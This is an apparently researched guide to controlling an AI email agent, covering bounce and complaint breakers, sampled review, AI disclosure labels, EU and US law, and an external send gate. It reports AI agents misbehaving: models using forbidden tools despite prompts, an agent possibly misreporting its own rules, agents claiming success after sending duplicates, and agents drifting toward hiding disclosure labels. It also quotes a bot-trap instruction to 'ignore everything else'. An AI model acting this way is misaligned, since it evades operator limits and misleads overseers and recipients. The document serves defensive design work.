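While the breaker is open, the agent can't answer people who asked for a demonstration. It would be better to keep the overall limit and let the employee reopen the healthy sources first than to give each source its own breaker. Separate breakers would let the agent keep answering these people while the event list is on hold, but they would be less likely to detect a problem. If the firm split its 40 messages evenly among four sources, each with a limit of three bounces, each breaker would again catch a 15% bounce rate on only 18% of days.

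### Harm that doesn't bounce

A message to a working address doesn't bounce just because it contains a false claim, is unwanted, or reaches the wrong Ann Lee. The email to Rob Pike arrived, as did the roughly 40 that iLands agents sent Jeff Sebo in a week.

The breaker can stop messages that contain false claims, even though it doesn't check for them. If 260 of the AI Village's 300 or so emails to charities and journalists bounced, a breaker shared by all the agents would have tripped by about the fourth message, provided the bounces came back quickly. That would have prevented nearly all the false claims.

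Complaints do measure whether people object, but most people who dislike an email don't complain. AWS warns that for each person who complains, there may be dozens who disliked the email and didn't. Suppose that one recipient in 20 dislikes the firm's emails and one in 50 of those complains. At 40 messages a day, the agent annoys two people a day, and the first complaint takes 25 days to arrive on average. By then 50 people have received an email they disliked. The firm's complaint rate is one in 1,000 messages, which is already SES's threshold for a review.

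Some complaints never reach the sender, so a breaker can't count them. People can complain to SES directly, and mailbox providers can report a sender to it through private channels. SES doesn't notify the customer of these individual complaints, include them in the customer's statistics or reveal who complained, but it may still put the account under review.

Mailbox providers differ in the complaint data they offer. Yahoo's *FAQs* describes a service that returns a copy of each message a user marks as spam, which the gate can use. Yahoo also has a dashboard of complaint rates, but Spam Resource (2025) reported at its launch that it required a minimum volume and that programs couldn't read it. Gmail's spam rate can be a dangerous signal for restarting. Google notes that filtering can make a high rate drop suddenly to zero, so a breaker that resumed sending when the rate improved might do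 so when delivery was at its worst.

### Replies, opt-outs and sampled review

Opt-outs are a better signal for a small sender because they are usually more common than complaints, come straight to the operator and identify the person. A one-click unsubscribe link, which Gmail requires in bulk senders' marketing email, sends the operator's server a request that the gate can count. If 1% of recipients normally opt out, three or more opt-outs among 40 messages happen by chance on fewer than one day in 100, so the firm could also stop sending at three. Some people opt out only because they no longer need the messages, so the employee should read what was sent before assuming something is wrong.

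A reply such as "You have the wrong person" or "I never asked for this" points to a fault that a bounce would not reveal. A language model can sort replies and stop further sending when several of this kind arrive.

A lack of replies can also indicate a problem. If one person in five normally answers within a day, the chance that 20 people in a row don't is about 1%. When that happens, the messages are probably going to spam folders or something is wrong with the text. The firm has few other ways to notice spam filtering.

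None of these signals reliably reveals a false statement, because the recipient may believe it. To catch false statements, a person has to read some of the messages after they go out. Suppose an employee reads 5 of each day's 40 messages, chosen at random by a program that the agent can't influence. If 10% of the messages contain a false claim, the employee has a 43% chance of seeing at least one of them on a given day and a 94% chance within five days. If only 1% do, finding the first one takes about 20 days on average, and around eight false messages will have gone out by then.

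These figures assume that the employee recognises every false claim. That requires checking each message against the customer's record, since an invented delivery date reads like a real one. The employee also needs a way to open the breaker by hand, as *Circuit Breaker* recommends for operations staff in general.

### Tripping the breaker on purpose

A low stop-loss makes it easy for outsiders to halt the firm's agent. Anyone could enter three nonexistent addresses in the firm's demonstration form, and the agent would stop until an employee restarted it. They could do it again the next morning. Yahoo recommends sending a confirmation message before any other mail to protect against malicious sign-ups, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself because the confirmation message would bounce too.

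The firm can count bounces from confirmation messages separately. When that count reaches its limit, the gate blocks messages to new addresses from the form but lets the agent keep writing to people who have already confirmed. The firm shouldn't ignore these bounces, because SES still counts them and a broken form would produce the same pattern.

If the operator collects bounce notices by email, forgery is another risk. A stranger could send three messages that look like delivery failures. The gate should accept a notice only if it arrives through an authenticated connection to the sending service and matches the ID of a message the gate sent.

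Complaints are harder to defend against. A competitor could request a demonstration from two real accounts, confirm both addresses and mark the replies as spam. No check on the recipient would catch this, and the providers would also count the complaints against the firm. Forged mail in the firm's name can also cause trouble, because Yahoo includes it in the mail it examines for enforcement. Yahoo advises domain owners to publish a DMARC policy telling receiving servers to quarantine or reject forgeries.

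## Labelling messages as machine-sent

The gate checks the disclosure label last. The label helps recipients judge what they are reading and find someone to complain to, but unlike the caps and the breaker, it doesn't stop any messages.

A label can make four separate claims:

- an AI system wrote the text;
- an AI system decided to send it;
- a named operator answers for it;
- the recipient can stop further messages in a stated way.

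The writer of a message isn't always the one who decides to send it. A salesperson who asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it and presses send has made that decision, even though the chatbot wrote the text. An agent can also choose to send a reminder that an employee wrote. In September 2026 Kgomo received a sales pitch from an iLands agent called Christopher, which disclosed that it was an AI. Kgomo still couldn't tell whether a person had used software to make contact or the software had made the decision.

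The same month, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from an agent that called itself Tenner in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). That email, Christopher's and the one the AI Village sent to Rob Pike all omit at least one of the four claims.

| Email | An AI wrote it | An AI decided to send it | Who answers for it | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
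| AI Village to Pike | In the sender's name and a notice at the end | Not stated | The project's name and web address | Not stated |
| Christopher to Kgomo | In the third paragraph and the footer | The footer says an agent sent it | The platform, but not the agent's owner | Says that "no" is enough |
| Tenner to Schneier | In the first sentence | Yes, the agent says it is acting alone | Nobody | Not stated |

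The example firm could make all four claims in 32 words: "An AI system wrote and sent this email for Alder Software. Nobody here read it first. Reply 'stop' to end these emails, or write to Dana Reed, who is responsible for them." A marketing department would most like to cut the second sentence, but only that sentence gives the recipient a reason to double-check a price or a date.

### Where to put the label

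The label can go in the text, the sender's name, the subject line or the message's headers, which are fields that mail programs read but mostly don't display.

| Place | When a person sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First line | On opening the email, and often in the inbox preview | Takes up the most valuable line of the message |
| Footer | After reading to the end | Many people stop earlier |
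| Sender's name | Before opening | Has room for only a few words |
| Subject line | Before opening | Stays in the thread when an employee takes over |
| Header | Usually never | Works only if the recipient's software uses it |

The first line is the best place for the full label. A second agent that wrote to Schneier described a survey of website sign-up forms at some length and mentioned that it was an AI only in its last paragraph, so a reader who stopped halfway would have thought a person had written the message.

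A short label in the sender's name or subject line lets recipients delete a machine-sent email unread, or write a filter rule that catches every email with that label. Tangermann reports that iLands emails to Futurism had "AI agent" in the subject line.

Email already has a header for automatic mail, Auto-Submitted, which the IETF standardised in 2004. A program sets it to "auto-generated" for a message it starts and "auto-replied" for an automatic answer. Its main purpose is to stop automatic responders from answering each other, so the firm's agent should use it. It is a poor AI label, though, because password resets and delivery notices can carry it too, and it doesn't identify the operator.

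*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), a newer proposal from two Google engineers, defines an Agent-of header that identifies a message as sent by an agent and lists the email addresses of the people responsible for the agent. A second header, Agent-attribution, holds coded data for more complicated arrangements. If one agent creates another, the new agent should receive the same information about who is responsible.

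Before relying on these headers, the receiving server has to check that the message has a valid DKIM signature and that the responsible person's address belongs to the domain that signed it. A DKIM signature is a code that lets the server confirm which domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts. The firm's agent can easily meet the second condition by naming an employee at the firm's own domain. An agent on a shared platform could not name its owner's Gmail address, because the platform can't sign for Gmail. The agent would have to name someone at the platform, or the platform would have to give each owner an address at its own domain.

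Even a valid signature shows only which domain made the claim. Chuang and Gustafsson state that the header does not imply trustworthiness. The proposal is an experimental draft that expires on 21 December 2026 unless they renew it, so an operator who adds the header now still needs a visible label.

### Labelling every message or answering when asked

Tenner's email to Schneier shows how easily an operator can confuse a duty to label messages with a ban on lying. The agent, which had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, listed its three rules: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and not to claim to be human if someone sincerely asks.

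Further down in the email, Tenner writes that it declares itself an AI in the first line of everything it posts, and that this is "one of my three rules". That rule isn't on the list, where the third rule only forbids a false answer to a question. Tenner may have adopted the stricter practice by itself, or it may have misreported its instructions. Either way, another agent with the same three rules could send unlabelled email without breaking any of them.

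A rule that a system must answer when asked whether it is a machine does little for people who receive email. They must first suspect that the sender is a machine and then write back to ask, which takes time and shows the sender that somebody reads the mailbox. In Codega's account, the Rascal employee who answered the iLands agent Valdris did not suspect that it was a machine. The rule makes more sense on the phone, where asking takes a few seconds. An operator needs both this rule and a labelling rule, because some people will overlook a label and ask.

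Tenner complained that many websites returned the same refusal whether or not it declared itself an agent, so "every incentive in that design points toward concealment". Email servers, by contrast, accepted six of its seven messages, and the seventh failed because of a missing entry in the Internet's address records. The label didn't help or hurt delivery, though a server's acceptance doesn't mean that anyone read the message.

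### Who answers for the message

The email to Pike came from "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", at an address on the AI Village's domain. Its signature included the project's name and web address. Even so, Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic, which develops Claude, would email strangers like this. Anthropic had no part in running the experiment, and Willison calls crediting the emails to the model a bad design choice.

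The mistake is understandable because readers see the sender's name first, and many more people have heard of Claude than of the AI Village. If the example firm signed its emails with a model's name, some complaints would go to the model's developer, which can't remove anyone from the firm's list. "Alder Software (AI)" would be a better sender name. "Dana Reed" would be worse than either, because it suggests that she wrote the email.

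The model's name matters to someone investigating a fault or comparing how often different models make things up. The gate can record it in its log or in a header, where it won't distract the recipient.

Kgomo goes further and wants any agent that starts a conversation to carry a verifiable account of its delegation. The account would state that an agent is speaking, whose authority it uses, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop the agent or answer for it. Kgomo compares this to a stamp on the message that leads back to a human.

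The new element here is the limit of the agent's authority. A customer who knows that the firm's agent may arrange demonstrations but may not agree on prices won't plan a budget around a discount the agent mentions. Kgomo also describes an email to the researcher Toby Ord from Sam Ellis, an agent that introduced itself as a journalist and said that a human operator reviews its decisions to publish. Ord could easily have assumed that the operator had also approved the email. A proper account of delegation would list permission to publish and permission to send emails separately.

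Parts of the technology exist. The Agent-attribution header has room for such a statement, although Chuang and Gustafsson leave most of its vocabulary to be defined later. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold electronic proof of an agent's identity and authorisations.

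Both methods can confirm who issued a statement about an agent's limits, but not that the operator enforces those limits. The firm could truthfully sign a statement that its agent may not agree on prices, and the agent could still offer a price if the gate doesn't check for one. Both sides could still cite the signed statement in a dispute.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the clearest rule for a business email. Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's guidelines apply this to agents that manage correspondence, including when the recipient represents a company. Under the guidelines, agents should also disclose whom they are acting for. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

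The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A firm that builds its own agent is therefore a provider as well as a user. If a firm buys a finished sales agent, the seller has to build in the disclosure. Providers outside the EU are also covered if people in the EU receive the output, unless the provider could not have foreseen that.

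Under the guidelines, Article 50(1) doesn't require disclosure of AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent. The possibility of human review isn't enough. An operator who moves from per-message approval to an autonomy envelope may therefore have to start labelling messages.

The guidelines also rule out several cheap substitutes for a label:

- a notice in the terms and conditions or behind a link;
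- a header or other mark that the reader can't see;
- a vague word such as "assistant";
- a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs".

An AI label at the top of an agent's email is an example of good practice. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but each new person must also get one. Since people forward business email to colleagues, labelling every message is simplest. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

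Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets transparency obligations, took effect on 2 August 2026. Reports of a delay to the Act can mislead operators, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period concerned Article 50(2), which requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. It applied to systems already on the market and ended on 2 December 2026.

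Article 50(2) also covers the text of an agent's emails. The guidelines have an exemption for "business to business applications", but it applies only to technical output that stays inside the company, so a sales email doesn't qualify. It is less clear how to mark a short email. A mark in the header is lost when someone copies the text into a new message, and the guidelines accept such fragile marks only in narrow cases.

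Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000.

California's bot law is narrower. According to the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), it forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in the state with intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the sender also intends to deceive the person about the content in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. According to a California Assembly analysis, a clear and conspicuous disclosure protects the sender from liability.

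The law probably doesn't cover an ordinary business email. It defines a bot as an automated online account, and the text of the California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, which a private inbox is not. AB 410 would have required bots to disclose what they are at first contact and truthfully answer questions about it. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists it as dead.

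Other states have focused on consumers. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction if the consumer clearly asks, and sets stricter rules for some licensed professions. A 2025 Maine law bars businesses from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice. Both laws could apply to an agent that emails shoppers but are unlikely to apply to one that emails a company about office software.

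US rules on calls focus more on identifying the caller than on disclosing the use of AI. The TCPA requires a message in an artificial voice to identify the caller at the start and provide a phone number or address, but it doesn't require callers to disclose that the voice is artificial. In California, before a machine that dials automatically can play a recorded message, a person must introduce the call in an "unrecorded, natural voice" and ask whether the other person consents to hear the recording. If this rule covers AI voices, as seems likely for scripted ones, an AI agent can't open such a call by itself.

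| Law | In force in December 2026 | Label needed on an AI email to a business contact? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, since 2 August | Yes, a visible one |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes, for older systems since 2 December | Yes, a machine-readable mark |
| California's bot law | Yes | Probably not |
| Utah and Maine | Yes | Probably not, unless the recipient is a consumer |
| CAN-SPAM | Yes | No, but marketing email must identify the sender and say it is an advertisement |
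| TCPA | Yes | No, because it covers calls and texts |

### How people respond to labels

In the best-known experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to a sales call from a human or a chatbot, and varied whether and when the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as skilled employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

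Customers judged the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script. The loss was smaller when disclosure came late in the call, which gives salespeople a reason to delay it. The calls took place in 2019, when few people had held a useful conversation with a machine, and customers with more AI experience reacted less strongly, so the size of the effect is probably a poor guide to email in 2026.

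More recent studies also find that labels change how people see the sender. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma*, with people in roles such as professors, analysts and managers. Those who disclosed that they had used AI were consistently trusted less than those who did not. Trust fell further when someone else exposed their AI use. Hiding AI use therefore protects trust only until someone discovers it, and a firm that sends thousands of emails has many chances to get caught.

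In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read hypothetical personal messages that either apologised or blamed someone, with or without an AI label, and estimated how likely a warm or a cold person would be to send them. Labelled messages revealed less about the sender's character. This fits the reaction to the AI Village's thank-you notes, which Willison said can't feel meaningful. The sender's warmth hardly matters when a message is about a demonstration time or an invoice number.

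Labels seem to have less effect on how people judge the content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, even though almost 95% of the participants who saw one believed it.

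In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants edited scientific abstracts written by people or by AI. When they knew that an AI had written the abstract, they were slightly less confident at first that reviewers would accept it, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Knowing the source made no difference to how much confidence they gained from editing.

The results may differ because a label mainly affects whether people spend time on a message. Luo's customers could hang up, while Gallegos's participants had agreed to read. The firm's recipients are between the two, since they can ignore an email but most of them asked to receive it.

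The firm can't easily measure the effect itself. Suppose 20% of people answer an unlabelled email and a label would reduce this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the firm would need to send about 900 emails of each kind. At 40 emails a day, the test would take 45 days. Half the recipients would get unlabelled emails, which EU law forbids for recipients in the EU. Testing two wordings of the label would avoid the legal problem.

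### Attaching the label outside the model

An agent that the firm judges by the replies it gets has the same incentive as a salesperson to play down the label. Even without any intent to deceive, an agent that tries different openings and keeps the ones that get answers may gradually move the disclosure to the end of the message or soften it to "your assistant". Instructions in the prompt can't reliably prevent this.

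The gate should therefore add the label after the agent has finished writing. The agent supplies only the body of the message, and the gate puts fixed text above it that the agent can't edit. Three details need care:

- Many emails contain both a plain-text and a formatted version, and the label has to appear in both.
- The agent's formatting must not be able to hide the label, for example by making it white on white. The simplest solution is to allow the agent only plain text.
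- The body must not contradict the label. "I was thinking about your company over breakfast" leaves a reader unsure which statement to believe.

The gate can enforce the first two with ordinary code. The third requires another model or a list of forbidden phrases, and either will miss some cases.

This arrangement protects the label from the agent but not from the operator. The firm's owner controls the gate and could delete the label in a minute, and has a reason to because the owner profits from replies. Only someone outside the firm can prevent that. A regulator can fine the firm, and a platform that hosts agents can add its own footer to every message those agents send.

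### Labelled email that people still don't want

People complained about the iLands emails even though they were clearly labelled. Some labels appeared next to material that made the sender seem more human. Tangermann describes an agent called Yun whose profile picture seems to show a child of about twelve or younger. Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and that looking for work was a matter of survival. Each reader knew that Yun was an AI, but Yun still appealed to the sympathy people feel for a struggling person.

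Christopher's email was more restrained. It offered Kgomo a specific criticism of a publishing project, disclosed that it came from an AI and made it easy to decline. Kgomo responded by asking separately whether the message is relevant, whether the recipient invited it, and whether the sender respects a refusal. Labelling a message doesn't settle any of these questions, so the gate has to deal with permission to contact someone before a label can do any good.

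Some recipients have started to refuse all AI email. In Easton's post *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*, ColonistOne, an agent that does marketing for a social network, describes pitching a story to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter with around 450,000 subscribers. The next day a bot replied that the email was AI-generated, that no human would read it, and that the newsletter had blocked the sender's entire domain. ColonistOne had been about to send four follow-ups and another cold pitch from the same domain, but stopped.

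The agent concluded that hiding AI authorship no longer works, because the bot had recognised the text without any label in the headers. But ColonistOne says its email signature identifies it as an AI. The bot may have read the signature, in which case an unlabelled email could have got through.

Some websites instead put instructions for machines in their sign-up forms. The second agent that wrote to Schneier had examined 257 forms on a network of discussion sites and found eight with such an instruction. The largest site asks bots to ignore everything else and type the answer to 24 + 24. This catches an agent that follows any instruction it reads, but a more careful agent will ignore it.

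Filters of this kind can disadvantage honest senders most. If people delete email with "AI agent" in the subject line, a sender who leaves those words out reaches more of them. ColonistOne's post also lists recipients who seem to lack such filters, starting with universities, so some of the unwanted email may go to them instead. A recipient could make concealment less useful by treating undisclosed AI email more harshly than labelled email, but this requires software that can recognise AI text, and that software will sometimes block email written by a human.

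An operator who writes only to people who asked has less incentive to leave off the label. Someone who requested a demonstration from Alder Software has a reason to open its reply, labelled or not. The main danger is a filter that the person's employer applies to all staff. If a filter rejects one of the firm's emails, the gate should bar the agent from writing to anyone at the recipient's domain and alert an employee. The employee can answer the request by phone, since a block on the firm's domain would also stop an email written by a person.

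## Where the checks must run

An operator can put a limit such as 40 messages a day in the agent's instructions, in a send gate that the operator runs, or in its account settings at the company that sends the mail. Even if the wording is the same, where the limit is placed can determine whether the agent's 41st message is sent. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) calls a limit soft if the agent has to apply it to itself, for example by reading in its prompt how much of its budget is left. Hard enforcement comes from a program outside the agent that counts the agent's actions and halts it at the limit, whether or not it cooperates.

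| Where the limit is | Works without the agent's cooperation | Can use the operator's customer records | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | No | Only what the prompt includes | Matters of judgement, such as which lead to write to first |
| The operator's send gate | Yes | Yes | Every condition in the envelope |
| The sending provider | Yes | No | A second cap in case the gate fails |

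A quota of 40 messages a day at the provider will stop message 41, but the provider can't distinguish a person who requested a demonstration from a stranger. The quota is still useful as an alarm. If the gate never allows more than 40 messages in any 24 hours, it never allows more than 40 in a calendar day, so the provider will refuse a message only if the gate has failed or something else is using the mailbox.

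### What instructions can and can't do

In *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), IBM researcher Baracaldo calls relying on the prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. Baracaldo recommends hard mechanisms for rules concrete enough to program, and soft ones for rules that nobody can define precisely, such as a ban on flattery. Nearly all of the example firm's envelope is concrete, but "Don't press people who seem reluctant" is too vague to program, so it belongs in the prompt, perhaps with a second model to check the drafts.

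*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested whether three fairly small models would follow a prompt that listed the permitted tools and banned all others. Each model got 200 tasks designed to elicit the use of a forbidden tool. One model rarely broke the rule, another broke it in more than a third of the tasks, and none followed it every time. When a program outside the model hid the forbidden tools and checked each request again, violations fell to zero. That result follows from the program's design, so it would hold for any model. The failure rates with the prompt alone would not, because Uppala forced the models to pick a tool every time and larger models may follow the prompt more often. An operator still can't find out in advance how often a given model will break the rule under unfavorable conditions.

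Instructions to the agent are useful even when a gate enforces the rules. An agent that can see it has five messages left today can choose the five most urgent, while a gate alone would pass the first five it receives.

Ye and Tan combined both kinds of enforcement in experiments on computing budgets. In the largest, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems under two conditions. One had up to six rounds and no budget. The other had three rounds, a budget of 50,000 tokens of text and a running display of the tokens left. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens without the budget to 3,461 with it. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.13).

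That saving must have come from the three-round limit, the displayed budget, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The hard budget of 50,000 tokens can't explain it, because the variance Ye and Tan report is so small that no limited run can have used more than about 30,000.

The hard budget did matter in a second experiment, where three agents shared the work of researching 50 topics. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor gets the token count only after a call to the model has finished, so it can refuse the next call but can't interrupt the current one.

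The other two experiments found different effects on quality. Across 24 crisis-communication tasks, limits saved 23% of tokens with no significant loss of quality, and one agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything. On 50 logic puzzles, the tightest settings for time and reasoning lowered the success rate to 70%, from 86% with the loosest.

Email is easier to limit than tokens because the gate can count each message before sending it. A message to one recipient counts as one, so the gate can enforce a cap of 40 exactly.

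### A send gate, step by step

The example firm's gate could work as follows. The agent supplies only a lead number, a step in the follow-up sequence and the text.

```
1  record = load lead_number
   if there is no record: hold

2  if record.address is on the suppression list: block
   if record.type is not on the allowed list: hold

3  if record.address is not verified: hold

The system combines the lead number and the step into a key, then does the rest in one database transaction. If the key already has a reservation, the system returns that reservation's status. If it doesn't, the system checks the caps and holds the message if any cap has been reached. Otherwise, it saves a reservation for the key with the status "reserved".

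5  if the breaker is open, or the address is now suppressed:
       delete the reservation and hold

6  message = label + text
   save status "sending"

7  result = send(message, key)

8  if the service accepted it: save status "sent"
   if the service refused it: delete the reservation, log why
   otherwise: save status "unknown", keep the place,
              alert an employee
```

The system checks the suppression list before the lead type because an employee may reasonably approve a message to an unusual type of lead, but nobody should be asked to approve one to a person who has opted out.

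Checking the address comes third because it is slow and an outside address checker charges a fee. Looking up two lists takes almost no time or money, so the gate should do that first and not check addresses for people it would refuse anyway. The same applies to any check that needs a language model. *NOMOS* (2026), which compares ways of enforcing written policies on agents, reports that fixed rules take microseconds per decision. A rival design, in which a model read the whole conversation before each important action, lengthened simulations by 74% on average. All of these checks run before the gate reserves a place under the caps, so that a slow checker doesn't tie up a place.

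The gate checks the breaker late because the breaker's state can change at any moment. If the gate checked it first and then waited two seconds for the address checker, the third bounce of the day could arrive during the wait. An opt-out could arrive then too, so step 5 checks the suppression list again. Even in this order, a message can leave just as the breaker trips, but at most one per running copy of the gate.

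The label goes on after every check that could hold the message, and nothing may alter the text afterwards.

A gate of this kind cannot detect mistakes in its own rules. *NOMOS* warns that an enforcement layer without judgement will execute such defects "exactly as written". If someone types a cap of 400 instead of 40, the gate will let 400 messages through. Before the agent starts, and after every change to the rules, an employee should propose one message that breaks each rule and confirm that the gate stops all of them.

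### Why the gate reserves a place before sending

If the gate counted a message only in step 8, two copies of it could both take the last place, as in Nylas's sample counter. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this failure with money. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a call that cost 23. The program checked the budget before each call and recorded the spending afterwards, so all three agents passed the check and together spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials, but the trials were almost identical, so the result doesn't predict how often the failure would occur elsewhere.

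Khan then had each agent reserve its spending in advance, under a lock that let only one agent reserve at a time. This kept spending within the budget in all 30 trials, but it also blocked calls that the budget could have covered. Because nobody can know the exact cost of a call beforehand, each agent had to reserve a cautious 31 units. Two such reservations come to 62, so only one agent got through, although two calls would have cost just 46. Email avoids this waste because the gate doesn't have to estimate anything.

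Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from public reports on GitHub between 2023 and 2026. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days. The problem recurs in 21 separately developed projects, but Khan selected projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common it is. A larger set of 110 entries adds feature requests and gaps that developers acknowledged. Khan attributes 27 of these to retry loops and 11 to several agents drawing on one budget, though a second rater agreed only moderately on the causes.

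Developers often fixed the bugs within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case where anyone had prevented the overrun before a user paid for it.

Tools that check afterwards have the same weakness even with a single agent. Khan gave five existing setups a cap of two cents and a task that kept retrying, and all five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three counted steps, which is a poor substitute for counting money. The other two tracked spending, but only after each call returned, so they let through the call that broke the cap. If the firm checked its email cap this way, it would send one email too many.

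To fix this, the firm needs only the single database transaction in step 4, provided every copy of the gate uses the same database. Khan's own solution is a library in the programming language Rust that rejects faulty budget code before it can run. In tests, both a locked counter in Python and Ye and Tan's software kept to the cap just as well.

Reserving a place under the cap before the other checks finish can hold a message unnecessarily. Suppose the cap is 40, 39 messages have gone out, and two proposals arrive together. The first takes the last place and the second goes on hold. The gate then finds that the first message's recipient has just opted out, so it frees the place, but the second message is already waiting for an employee. The firm can have the gate retry held messages after a few minutes, repeating every check.

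### When the result is unknown

Sometimes the gate hands over a message but gets no clear answer, because the connection drops or the gate crashes. The last saved status shows what may have happened.

| Last saved status | What may have happened | What the gate does on restart |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing went out | Accepts a new proposal |
| Reserved | Nothing went out | Deletes the reservation |
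| Sending | The message may have gone out | Changes the status to "unknown" and keeps the place |
| Sent | The service accepted the message | Nothing |

The gate saves "sending" before it contacts the service because, without that entry, a crash just before the request would look the same as a crash just after it.

The design follows *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a software layer between agents and everything they can affect. The layer saves each intended action and reserves the allowance for it before contacting any outside service. If the action definitely did not start, the layer returns the allowance. If the outcome is unclear, it neither returns the allowance nor repeats the action. It never treats a timeout, a missing response or a crash as evidence that nothing happened. Zhang tested crashes at six points in the process, and the restarted system sent no action twice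 in any of these tests.

Leaving the decision to the agent is riskier, even when the agent is careful. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studies how agents cope with faults deliberately introduced into their tools. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and the request timed out. The agent listed recent posts before trying again, but the first request took effect late and the post appeared twice. In another run, GPT-5.4-mini sent a duplicate email after a server error. Both agents reported that they had completed the task.

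The gate can query the sending service to check whether it has the message. If the query doesn't find the message, the service may just not have it yet, as was probably the case with the LinkedIn post. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a system that takes this risk when a service doesn't recognise repeated requests. The system retries after confirming that the first attempt has not succeeded, and the paper acknowledges that a small window for duplicates remains.

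If the service does recognise repeated requests, the gate can safely retry with the same key. Opus 5.5 did so with a post on another network, Mastodon, and the post appeared once. The key has to stay the same across attempts, however. *Verified Tool Calls* computes it from the agent's ID, the type of action, the content and a block of time:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{action}, \text{content}, \text{time block})$$

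This formula suits a program that repeats a request word for word within a few seconds, but it works less well for an email agent. If the agent rewrites its greeting before trying again, or retries just after a new time block begins, the formula produces a new key. The firm's key uses only the lead number and the step, so a reworded second attempt at the same follow-up still counts as the same message.

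Without such a service, the firm should count a request with no clear result against the cap and let an employee decide what to do. If one request in 500 has no clear result, the firm loses one message every 12 or 13 days. During an outage at the sending service, eight unclear results would use up the hourly cap and the gate would stop automatically. It should stop, because some of those eight messages may have arrived.

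### Nylas's outbound rules

Nylas offers a version of the provider-side check for the mailboxes it hosts for agents. It introduced rules for outgoing mail in April 2026 and took them out of beta in June (Nylas, 2026). The description below is the company's own account of its product.

A Nylas customer writes a rule with one or more conditions and an action, such as blocking every message to a competitor's domain. Nylas checks the rules after the agent's program asks to send a message and before the message reaches the mail system. If a blocking rule matches, the program gets error 403, and the message is neither delivered nor saved in the sent folder. A rule has no effect until the customer attaches it to a workspace, which is a group of mailboxes that share settings.

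Conditions on recipients cover the To, Cc and Bcc fields and the addresses given to the mail server during delivery, which may differ from those in the message. Checking only the To field would miss anyone copied in secret. Zhang likewise requires a program to declare every actual recipient rather than get approval for only the most convenient one.

These rules are better at blocking a few recipients than at permitting only a few. Nylas's *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* suggests using them to keep an agent to a vetted list, but the documentation has an "in list" operator and no "not in list". The customer can instead write a blocking rule that combines "is not" conditions, one for each permitted address or domain, up to a maximum of 50. "Is not" is true only if none of the recipients match, so the rule would not block a message sent to both a permitted person and a stranger. The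 firm avoids that problem by sending each message to one person, but it will soon have more than 50 leads. It should check lead types in its own gate and use Nylas's rules as a second copy of the suppression list.

If Nylas can't run a rule, for example because it can't read the list the rule refers to, it blocks the message and returns error 503, which tells the program that it may try again later. Muhammad, in *Guardrails for Autonomous Email Agents*, a post that first appeared on Nylas's site, calls a security control "decorative" if it lets messages through when it breaks. The firm's own gate should also send nothing when it can't run its checks, for example when its database is down and it can't count messages or look up opt-outs.

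If someone deletes a suppression list, rules that refer to it stop matching its addresses, so mail to those people goes through without an error. To detect this, the firm could put one of its own addresses on the list and send that address a message each morning. If the message arrives, the list is missing or no longer in force.

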